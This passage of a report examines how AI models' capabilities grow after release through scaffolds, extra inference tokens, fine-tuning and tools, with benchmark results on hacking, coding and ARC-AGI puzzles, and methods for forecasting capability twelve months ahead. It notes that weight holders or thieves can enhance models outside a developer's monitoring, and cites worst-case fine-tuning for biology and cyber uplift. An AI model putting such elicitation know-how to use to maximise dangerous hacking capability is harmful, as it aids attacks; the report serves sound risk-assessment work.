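| Route | Who can use it | Cost | What the developer of a closed model can see or stop |
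|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Developer, customers, weight holders | Often no training; otherwise about 0.01–0.1% of the original training compute | Can withdraw its own tools, but not those on a customer's computer |
| Prompting | Developer, customers, weight holders | No training; up to 10 times more inference for step-by-step answers | Sees every prompt and can refuse it |
| Scaffolds | Developer, customers, weight holders | No training; 80–100 times more inference for some early agents | Sees the requests, but not the program that sends them |
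| Choosing among attempts | Developer, customers, weight holders | Up to 200 times more inference; about 0.05% of training compute for a trained checker | Can limit repeated requests, unless the customer spreads them over many accounts |
| More inference compute | Developer, customers, weight holders | As much as the user will pay | Sets the prices and limits |
| Many agents | Developer, customers, weight holders | Roughly the cost of one run for each agent | Can limit total use |
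| Fine-tuning | Developer, weight holders; customers if the developer sells the service | From 0.04% to 10% of training compute | Can inspect the data or end the service |
| Further training under the same name | Developer | About 1% of pretraining compute until late 2024, and more since | Makes the decision itself |

The developer of a closed model can observe most routes at least partly, because every request passes through its computers. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers watch for risky enhancements and respond by restricting features or access. These measures don't work against people who have the model's weights, because they can use every technique in the table out of the developer's sight, including a form of further training if they have enough data and computing power. Someone who steals a closed model's weights can do the same.

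### Compute-equivalent gain

It is hard to compare eight more hacking tasks with a five-point rise on a biology test. Davidson and colleagues introduced a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*: the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement an enhancement gives. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
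2. Measure its score with the enhancement.
3. Find the training compute C′ at which an unenhanced model would reach that higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The fictional model Marlin 1 solved 30 hacking tasks in the company's tests and 38 with better prompting. Its training took 10^25 calculations. A smaller model, which the company trained in the same way with a tenth of the compute, solved 18, so ten times more compute added 12 tasks. If that trend continues, solving eight more tasks by adding training compute would take 8/12 of another tenfold step, so C′ = 10^(8/12) × C, or about 4.6 × 10^25 calculations. The compute-equivalent gain from better prompting is therefore about 4.6.

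Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They took results from published papers and estimated gains in two main ways. Where a small enhanced model beat a larger plain one, the ratio of their training compute gave a minimum. For example, a 6-billion-parameter model with a trained checker for its maths answers beat a 175-billion-parameter model without one. The larger model had taken about 26 times more compute, so the gain was more than 26. (Parameters are the numbers that make up the weights.)

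In other cases they used a curve, as in the Marlin example. One team trained its checker on each step of a solution rather than only on the final answer, which raised accuracy by 8 points. A model with 200 times more pretraining compute had scored 20 points higher, so the gain was equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

Most of the enhancements studied improved a model at least as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many improved it more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Some enhancements, however, multiplied the cost of every answer.

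### What reasoning models changed

That survey came out before reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1, in late 2024. Epoch AI estimated its gain over GPT-4o at a factor of about 9 on graduate-level science questions. Across several pairs of models and three science and maths benchmarks, the gains ranged from about 1 to 100, with a central estimate of 10. The reasoning training and the longer thinking at run time contributed about equally, so each would account for a factor of roughly three. These figures are rough, partly because outsiders have to guess which models share a base model.

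Users once had to ask models for step-by-step answers, but reasoning models work that way by default, so much of the gain now comes from developers rather than users. Further training by the developer has become a much more powerful way to improve a model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that until about September 2024, most language models took 100 times more compute to pretrain than to post-train. Developers then increased post-training quickly, so the old figure of under 1% is no longer a safe guide to what they spend.

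Epoch AI considers it likely that o1 used the same base model as GPT-4o. If so, o1's improvement counts as added capability rather than successor capability, even though OpenAI sold it under a new name. An assessor who signed a twelve-month opinion on GPT-4o at its release in May 2024 would then have had to allow for a roughly tenfold gain on some tasks by the end of the year.

### What the measure hides

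The result depends heavily on the curve. Marlin 1 gains eight tasks from better prompting in every row below, but the rows make different assumptions about how much more training would have helped:

| Tasks added by ten times more training compute | Compute-equivalent gain of the better prompting |
|---|---|
| 16 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 100 |

A very large gain may therefore mean only that extra training does little for that benchmark. When Davidson and colleagues fitted a curve to the results of Google's maths fine-tuning combined with majority voting, they got a gain of 1.2 million on one benchmark. They considered some of their estimates implausible. Their first estimate for step-by-step prompting was above 9 on many benchmarks, but it relied on models trained on too little data for their size. With a different family of models, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of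 eight benchmarks. The eighth result was meaningless because the larger model did worse than the smaller one.

Gains also differ by task. Toolformer's gains ranged from none in translation to more than 20 in maths. Epoch AI found that reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks it examined. A typical gain in maths or coding is therefore weak evidence about the gain in virology.

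An assessor also cannot simply multiply the gains of several enhancements. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the combined effect is usually much smaller than the product. They cite AlphaCode, a coding system whose success rate rose from 6.7% to 12.2% as its makers added six techniques in turn, although three of the six slightly lowered it. Some gains also overlap. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), a scaffold that prompted an agent to stop and report difficulties improved its average scores on a set of unfamiliar games, but the agent also used more inference. An assessor who counted the scaffold and inference gains separately might count part of the same improvement twice.

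The measure is undefined for some tasks. For example, no amount of extra training lets a model without a network connection break into a network, so C′ does not exist. Many of the most worrying tasks are of this kind, and for them an assessor has to compare the model's scores on the tasks themselves with different scaffolds.

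## How much released models have improved

The fictional Marlin 1 went from 30 solved tasks to 62 in a year. To learn how often real models improve that much, a researcher could test a model at release, then retest the same weights every few months with the best methods available at the time. The main studies from 2025 and 2026 instead compare scaffolds, rank models or look for a sensible testing budget, so they give only indirect evidence of how a model's performance changes after release.

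A higher score is evidence of improvement only if the same weights were tested on the same tasks and marked in the same way. The method used to get the score also needs a date, to show whether the assessment before release missed the capability or a later method added it. New scaffolds often use more tokens than old ones, so a fair comparison gives both the same token budget. The people who build a scaffold should not have seen the tasks used to score it, because they could build in the answers.

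### More compute at run time

Inference compute is the easiest enhancement to study, because an evaluator can change the budget without changing anything else. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, in one simple scaffold. Each model could spend 5 to 30 million tokens on a task, depending on the benchmark. It summarised its earlier work when its memory filled up and could submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs, the software marked each answer right or wrong, and in the other half it confirmed only that the answer had been saved.

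The gains below are averages across the six models, in percentage points, over the largest budget that evaluators typically use:

| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (jobs on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
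| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large averages are each uncertain by more than ten points either way, and the FrontierMath set contained only 12 problems.

The gains were small for different reasons. On HealthBench, extra tokens did not help, even though the usual budget is tiny. On the two software benchmarks, evaluators already use large token budgets. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on those benchmarks by about 25%. A developer who tested coding with 1 million tokens would therefore have substantially underestimated performance, but testing with the largest customary budget would have revealed almost all of it.

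The scoring was generous, since a model got credit if any of its answers was right, even with no way to tell which one was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. People who ask a model a hard question usually have no answer key, so they would get less out of the extra compute.

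Token budgets make a larger difference in hacking. AISI measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes with a given probability. At a probability of 80%, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon of the best models AISI tested from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For another recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. In the data McFadyen and colleagues analysed, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even the higher estimates are lower bounds.

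Results on longer attacks follow the same pattern. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on two simulated targets, a corporate network and an industrial control system. Increasing the number of tokens from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%.

Nearly all of these gains count as missed capability, because the weights and tasks stayed the same, the techniques were simple, and the cost was affordable. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes joint work with the security company Irregular, reports an average cost of about $10 for a run at the 50-million-token limit, and a maximum below $60. A full evaluation costs far more, since it needs many tasks and several runs of each. Testing with a lower token limit can change the verdict on a model. In AISI's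 example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a capability threshold.

The problem is growing because newer models make better use of long runs. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. A fixed testing budget that was adequate for last year's model may therefore miss more of what this year's model can do. Prices are also falling, so a budget that only a government could afford at release may be ordinary a year later, and an opinion for the year ahead would have to allow for that.

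### Better scaffolds on the same model

AISI used SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems from open-source projects, to compare the strongest model in a minimal scaffold at each date with the strongest combination of a model and an outside developer's scaffold. The difference peaked in late 2024, when the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, a new model in the minimal scaffold did not match the best agent built on the previous generation, so in software engineering better scaffolds improved results more than a new generation of models did.

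The two lines later moved closer together. AISI cannot tell whether scaffolds now matter less, the benchmark has become too easy, or scaffold builders need time to catch up with new models. Like AISI's other trend lines, the comparison switches to a new model whenever a stronger one appears.

Two tests of Claude Opus 4.5 hold the model fixed, and their results point in opposite directions. One used CORE-Bench, in which an agent receives the code and data behind a scientific paper, has to get the code running, and answers questions about the results. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests many models in standard scaffolds, first scored Opus 4.5 at 42%. About a week later, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the project that the model did far better in Anthropic's Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the leaderboard's team checked and got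 78%.

The team then reviewed the failures by hand. It accepted the model's answers on eight tasks that the software had marked wrong and dropped one task that had become impossible, which raised the score again, to 95%. Better marking rather than the scaffold accounted for 17 of the 53 points gained since the first score.

Switching to Claude Code also raised Sonnet 4's score from 33% to 47% and Sonnet 4.5's from 44% to 62%. But Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points lower in Claude Code than in the old scaffold, so an evaluator who chose a scaffold by testing both on Opus 4.1 would have picked the worse one for Opus 4.5.

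The second test found no gain. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, compares two commercial coding products with METR's own general-purpose scaffolds. Opus 4.5 ran in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. GPT-5 ran in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, which generates several possible actions before each step and carries out the one it rates highest. When METR repeatedly resampled its results at random, Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex came out ahead of Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed a preliminary estimate.

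METR cautions that people usually check on these products as they work, whereas the tests left the agents alone, and that a version of GPT-5 tuned by OpenAI for Codex might have done better with Codex. The contrast with CORE-Bench is still useful because Opus 4.5 and Claude Code appear in both. The tasks differed, but so did the scaffolds that Claude Code was compared with. CORE-Bench's original scaffold seems to have suited Opus 4.5 badly, so a large gain from a new scaffold may mostly reflect how poor the old one was.

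Gundlach, Brown and colleagues looked for wider patterns in the same leaderboard's data, which cover 18 models. At a given price, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model. In the most extreme cases, a scaffold built for one benchmark matched a general one at about a hundredth of the cost. On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, changing the scaffold helped some models and hurt others. These findings are a reason to test several scaffolds. However, Gundlach and colleagues add that the data are too sparse to show whether scaffolds have improved over time, so the analysis doesn't provide the rate of improvement needed for an opinion on the year ahead.

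Some scaffolds add almost nothing. In *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (2026), Claude Fable scored 81.1% on a set of software tasks without the scaffold and 82.4% with it. On nine command-line tasks, it had a perfect score either way. On 53 further tasks, which graders marked against a list of criteria, Fable scored higher with the scaffold on 17 and lower on four. Much of this apparent benefit came from writing longer answers, and after an adjustment for length, Fable did better with the scaffold on 20 tasks and worse on 33.

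### New designs or just more attempts?

AI systems can now redesign a model's scaffold, the code around the model, by running a task, studying the failures and rewriting that code. If this works well, old models should keep improving for as long as someone runs the process. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of redesign with spending the same budget on repeated attempts in the original scaffold. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1.

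| Method | Average score when the model judges its own work | Average score when tests reveal which attempts succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts, original scaffold | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Automatically redesigned scaffold, one final attempt | 67.4% | 69.7% |

Without reliable feedback, the redesigned scaffolds did slightly worse than the original. With feedback they did a little better, but still much worse than plain repetition. Even with five final attempts, they reached only 79.0%. Wang and colleagues also found that the scaffolds carried over poorly to tasks outside the set used to develop them.

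Many reported gains may reflect capability that earlier testing missed. If a scaffold from June helps a model mostly by giving it extra attempts, a tester could have had most of that benefit in February by allowing more attempts. That gain should be counted as missed capability rather than added capability, even though the scaffold came later.

Redesigning the scaffold did help on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of long, unfamiliar computer games. Adapting the scaffold to each game beat repeated refinement in a fixed scaffold by 80% at the same budget. Wang and colleagues think it helped because the games are hard and unfamiliar and give detailed feedback during play. An attack on an unfamiliar computer network has some of the same features, so the disappointing results on Terminal-Bench offer little reassurance about cybersecurity.

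Scaffolds from stronger models are another possible exception. *AI4AI at Test-Time* reports that GPT-5.4-mini averaged 48.8% accuracy when it answered directly and 76.3% across 57 runs with scaffolds that other models had built. Every run with a scaffold beat the direct answers, and the builders never saw the test questions. However, a single direct answer is an easy baseline to beat, and some of the gain may come from the kind of extra work at run time that Wang and colleagues controlled for.

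### When outsiders got more than the first tests

The best-documented gain by an outside company is on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, keeps some puzzles private and tests submitted systems on them itself. ARC Prize (2025) verified a score of 31% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro alone and 54% for the same model in a system by Poetiq, a small AI company. Poetiq's software has the model repeatedly improve its solution in response to feedback. The cost per puzzle rose 38-fold, from $0.81 to about $31.

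TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) dates Poetiq's first announcement to November 20, 2025, days after Google released Gemini 3. Poetiq, an outside company, used Gemini 3 to score higher at a lower cost than Google's own high-compute mode, Gemini 3 Deep Think, which had scored 45% at $77.16 per puzzle.

This is strong evidence of a real gain, because the weights were the same, the puzzles were private and a third party did the marking. It is weaker evidence that Poetiq's design produced the whole gain, because the budgets were far from equal. Gemini 3 Pro already had the capability at release, but it was missed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists two verified systems from September 2025 that also improved their solutions in a loop, one of which cost $3,648 for the whole test, so a careful evaluator could have tried something similar on the day the model came out.

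On ARC-AGI-3, it was the developer that found more than the outside testers. The score depends on how many actions the AI needs to finish each game, compared with people. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and it dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what happened when the company switched on two features it already used in its own products. One keeps the reasoning and the other summarises old moves. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. (The model's official score was 7.8%, but on a different set of games, so a comparison between that and 38.3% would exaggerate the gain.)

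ARC Prize replied that using a standard setup without special settings keeps the comparison between models fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That rule is sensible for ranking models, but a risk assessor needs to know the most a model can do. For that purpose, Gundlach and colleagues recommend running several scaffolds and taking the best result.

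ARC Prize has since adopted both approaches. For *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it ran the model on the same private games in two ways. In the standard scaffold, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, while in the other it kept its full reasoning. At the highest effort setting, it scored 62.7% with only its notes and 98.6% with its full reasoning. At the low setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. Keeping the full reasoning also cost less, at about $17,300 instead of $26,100 for the highest setting. These results are more convincing than OpenAI's because the benchmark's owner ran both arrangements and the games were not public.

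Results on the public games deserve less weight. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that ARC Prize hired researchers to build general scaffolds around three of these games and then tried the scaffolds on the full public set. One scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game but left it at 0% in another. ARC Prize also published a scaffold that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves.

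NVIDIA reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on the 25 public games in NVIDIA's agent system, which has a long-term memory and a supervisor that steps in when the agent gets stuck. ARC Prize's official figure for the model is about 30%. NVIDIA warns against attributing the difference to its system, since the reasoning setting and the rest of the test also differed. Self-reported scores for the public games on the community leaderboard rose from 50.2% in March 2026 to 100% in late July, but most entries do not name the model, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from better models rather than better scaffolds.

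### Fine-tuning open models

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that people have checked, the experimenters behind *DCAS* measured how much fine-tuning adds to open models. They ran two open base models and four fine-tuned descendants in four scaffolds. The models in italics are the starting points:

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
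| *Qwen3-32B* | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| SERA | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| *Qwen3-30B* | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

A model's score can drop sharply when it is run in a different scaffold. Nebius, which its developer trained on records from OpenHands, scores 49.7% in OpenHands but 20.4% in mini-swe-agent, a scaffold of only about 100 lines. SWE-Lego scores 8.4% in OpenCode, mostly because OpenCode cannot read the format the model uses to request tools. Training Nex-N1 on records in several formats did not solve the problem.

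Fine-tuned models thus do worse in unfamiliar scaffolds than in their best one, but they still beat their base models in 15 of the 16 combinations. The average gain is 23.7 points in OpenHands, 19.5 in Claude Code, 15.5 in mini-swe-agent and 5.9 in OpenCode. An assessor could reasonably discount a headline gain before applying it to another setting, but not to zero. The figures are not fully comparable, because the OpenHands scores for the fine-tuned models come from published reports, while the experimenters ran nearly all the other tests themselves.

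Fine-tuning can sometimes work with little data. The same experimenters trained a model on 576 successful runs by another open model, GLM-4.7, which had made a plan before each run. The trained model improved in several scaffolds not used in training. Prompting two of the models in the table to write a plan before starting helped less, raising scores by about two points.

A developer can try to measure added capability before it publishes a model's weights. In August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate how dangerous others could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the fine-tuned model did less well than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's High threshold in both fields. In biology, the fine-tuned model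 was at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models. The study informed OpenAI's decision to publish the weights, but it used the training methods of mid-2025, so it cannot rule out larger gains from later methods.

Some evidence suggests that such gains have a ceiling. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates how well a model can do after post-training, given its pretraining compute. The estimate is close to the best result that developers achieved at each level of compute. On four of six tasks, this upper limit stayed fairly stable over time, meaning that developers got little more out of a given amount of pretraining with later post-training recipes than with earlier ones. The analysis covers many models instead of following one, and it leaves out scaffolds and tools, but it counts against the assumption that every base model keeps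 getting better as techniques advance.

### Gains that newer models absorb

Poetiq's result was remarkable in November 2025, but by July 2026 a newer model did far better on the same benchmark without a scaffold. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a verified score of 90.4% for that model. *ARC-AGI-3* describes this as a general pattern. Step-by-step reasoning began as a technique in outsiders' prompts and was later built into o1, and ARC Prize expects the best general ideas from today's scaffolds to be built into models too.

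The old model keeps its gain after absorption. Gemini 3 Pro can still reach 54% with Poetiq's software, and an opinion on that model would have to count that result. But the gain matters less in practice once people can get a better result from a newer model with less effort. It still matters to people who cannot get the newer model, or who prefer an open-weight one because nobody can watch or stop them. AISI also finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

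### Missed or added

The table classifies gains by the rule from the Marlin example, which counts a gain as missed if a competent evaluator could have found it at release. Most of the large gains on closed models were missed in this sense, and several appeared within weeks. They resemble Marlin's step from 30 to 38. There is much less evidence for gains like Marlin's later steps, from 38 to 62. The clearest cases of added capability come from fine-tuning open models. For closed models, the evidence does not show whether capability grows little after the first few weeks or whether researchers have not measured the growth.

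| Source | Model and change | Result | Time after release | Missed or added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's system | 31% to 54% | Days | Missed |
| *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* | Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | 42% to 78% | Weeks | Missed |
| ARC Prize | GPT-6 Astra with its reasoning kept | 62.7% to 98.6% | At most three months | Missed |
| AISI | Best models on hacking tasks, with 20 times more tokens | Time horizon from about 2 to 14 hours | Months | Missed |
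| McFadyen and colleagues | Six models on maths and expert questions, with more tokens | About 12 points more | 3 to 13 months | Missed |
| McFadyen and colleagues | Six models on software and medicine, with more tokens | 0.3 to 1.3 points more | 3 to 13 months | Almost no gain |
| METR | Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in commercial scaffolds | No significant change | About 3 and 6 months | No gain |
| Wang and colleagues | Three models in redesigned scaffolds, without feedback from tests | 68.2% to 67.4% | About 5 months | No gain |
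| *AI4AI at Test-Time* | GPT-5.4-mini in scaffolds by stronger models | 48.8% to 76.3% | Months | Added if the builder is newer than the model, otherwise missed |
| *DCAS* | Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned, in OpenHands | 29.0% to between 50.5% and 54.2% | Up to about 16 months | Added |
| *DCAS* | The same fine-tuned models in three other scaffolds | From 10.0 points less to 29.6 more | Up to about 16 months | Added, with one loss |
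| Wallace and colleagues | gpt-oss, fine-tuned for the worst case | Still below o3 | Before release | Added, as an advance estimate |

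## Forecasting a model's capability twelve months ahead

An auditor can check a company's cash forecast against its past results. A released AI model rarely has a comparable history, because few people retest the same weights over a year. Forecasters use four main methods to get around this:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a trend | Dated scores of the best models so far | An expected score for the best model on a later date |
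| Scaling laws across many models | Training compute, release dates or other measures for many models, with their test scores | An expected score for a model with given inputs |
| Heavy elicitation now | The released model, with more fine-tuning, better scaffolds or more compute than most users have | A score that ordinary users may reach later |
| Structured expert forecasts | A precise question with a date, and the judgment of several people | A probability or a range |

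Heavy elicitation is the only one of these forecasting methods that has to involve the released model itself. Trends and scaling laws describe other models, and experts may rely on any of this evidence.

### Extending a trend

If something doubles every d months, then over t months it grows by a factor of

growth = 2^(t/d)

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives doubling times for models' time horizon on hacking tasks. The time horizon here is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that a model completes with 80% probability. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It gave each model a simple scaffold and 2.5 million tokens per task, then fitted an exponential curve to the results of the best model at each date.

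In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, which implies growth by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, over a year. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, which implies a factor of 2^(12/4.7), or about 5.9.

The difference between the two rates could easily change an assessor's conclusion. AISI estimates a time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a policy set its threshold at one hour, the best model, starting from 16 minutes, would reach it in about 15 months at the slower rate and 9 months at the faster one. A twelve-month forecast would therefore show the threshold being crossed only at the faster rate.

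Two new models then exceeded both trends. A year of growth at the faster rate would turn 16 minutes into about an hour and a half. Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, less than a year after Sonnet 4.5, and solved each of the suite's six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them within the token limit and the sixth when AISI removed the limit. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

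AISI warns that its curve "is not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". The curve is based on few models, although leaving out any one of those before Mythos Preview only moves the doubling time to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. No single model therefore determines the trend, but this check could not have shown that the next two models would depart from it.

The suite also has few tasks left that challenge the newest models. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and without the token limit these models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them. AISI has since built harder tests, but *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have already beaten the hardest of its simulated networks.

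The token limit keeps results comparable over time, but the trend then describes only how models perform under a low token limit. In the AISI results described earlier, raising the limit to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. That sevenfold increase is more than a year of growth at the faster rate, so a forecaster who starts from the low-limit figure can underestimate a model's current capability by that much.

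### Scaling laws across many models

A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to many models, that links what went into a model to how well it performs. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of forecasting performance, each starting from either a model's training compute or its release date. The release date doesn't directly affect performance, but later models tend to have bigger budgets and better training methods.

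Two of the six methods predict a benchmark score directly from the starting point, using an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0% and 100%. The other four first predict a measure of general ability with a straight line, then convert it to a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. One measure is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The other, PC-1, is a single number that summarises a model's results on many benchmarks.

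To test the methods, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next one, then repeated this with more groups in the fit. The table gives the typical error for the best models, in percentage points. (It is a root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses.)

| Intermediate measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
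|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

A forecast with an error of 8 points is useful if the threshold is 30 points away, but not if the threshold is 5 points away. But some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the results are weak evidence of how large the errors would be over a full year. The benchmarks also consisted of questions and short problems rather than long tasks for agents.

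The release date was a better predictor than training compute in both two-step methods. One possible reason, which Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, is that algorithms have improved so quickly that training compute no longer indicates well what a model can do. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 calculations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records. A forecaster who assumed that a record required a larger training run would have failed to predict those records.

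*Pretraining loss* is a possible replacement. It measures how badly a base model predicts text, so lower is better. It reflects improvements in algorithms as well as extra compute. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes it as a measure that developers could share. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

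Pretraining loss leaves out much of what determines a model's capability. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on an index that Anthropic compiles from many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss than o3, at 0.876, but scores only 137. A forecast based on loss alone would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

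### Heavy elicitation as a preview

An assessor can push the released model as far as current methods allow instead of studying other models. The idea is that many users will be able to do in a year what only a well-funded expert can do today, because prices will have fallen and good scaffolds will have spread. OpenAI took this approach in its worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss.

Results from Pimpale and colleagues give a sense of how far ahead a preview might reach. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in their simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold known to use the model got 62.2%. They therefore made two forecasts, one for models in the simple scaffold and one based on the best results that anyone had published:

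| Benchmark | January 2026, simple scaffold | January 2026, best published methods | 90% reached, simple scaffold | 90% reached, best published methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 54% | 87% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 55% | 66% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

Better elicitation was equivalent to almost two years of progress in new models on the software benchmark, and to six months on Cybench, the hacking benchmark. Pimpale and colleagues think the difference arose because people had put much less effort into scaffolds for Cybench. A small gap between ordinary and heavy elicitation can thus mean either that the model can do little more than it has shown or that nobody has tried very hard to elicit more.

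A preview also can't include techniques that nobody has invented yet. An assessor who fine-tuned a model as hard as possible in early 2024 would not have produced the gains that reasoning training brought later that year. A forecast should therefore start from the result of heavy elicitation and add an allowance for new methods.

### Structured expert forecasts

In a structured forecast, several people answer the same precise question, such as "Will anyone get Marlin 1 to solve 60 of these 100 tasks by March 1 next year?" They usually give their probabilities separately, read one another's reasons and then revise. An organiser combines the answers, for example by taking the median. The joint forecasts planned in the EU are likely to draw on this kind of judgment. Experts can consider evidence that does not fit into a formula, such as a product the developer is about to launch. The organiser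 can also use scoring rules to learn over time whose probabilities deserve trust.

A recent assessment of Anthropic shows the appeal and difficulty of relying on expert judgment. METR got access to internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Even with unusual access, METR gave a range whose upper end is more than double its lower end.

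Outsiders also cannot repeat the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. An expert opinion on a model's future could easily have the same problem, since a developer's product plans are among the most useful and most secret evidence.

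### The part due to enhancements alone

AISI's trend, like most others, tracks each new best model. If the best model's time horizon grows 5.9 times in a year, most or all of that growth may come from models that did not exist at the start of the year. A forecast for one released model should include only the gains from enhancements to that model.

AISI's trend also combines entirely new models with updates released under an old name. One such update, a newer version of Mythos Preview, solved one simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts and another in 3 of 10.

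SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk assessment, tried to estimate the enhancement part directly. Its motive was practical. If someone publishes or steals a model's weights, people can keep adding enhancements, and a risk assessment should allow for that. Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, started from the survey by Davidson and colleagues and proceeded in four steps:

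1. They listed published enhancements from 2020 to 2023 by date, each with its compute-equivalent gain.
2. They adjusted each gain to an imagined "average task", because a method that helps greatly with maths may do nothing for translation.
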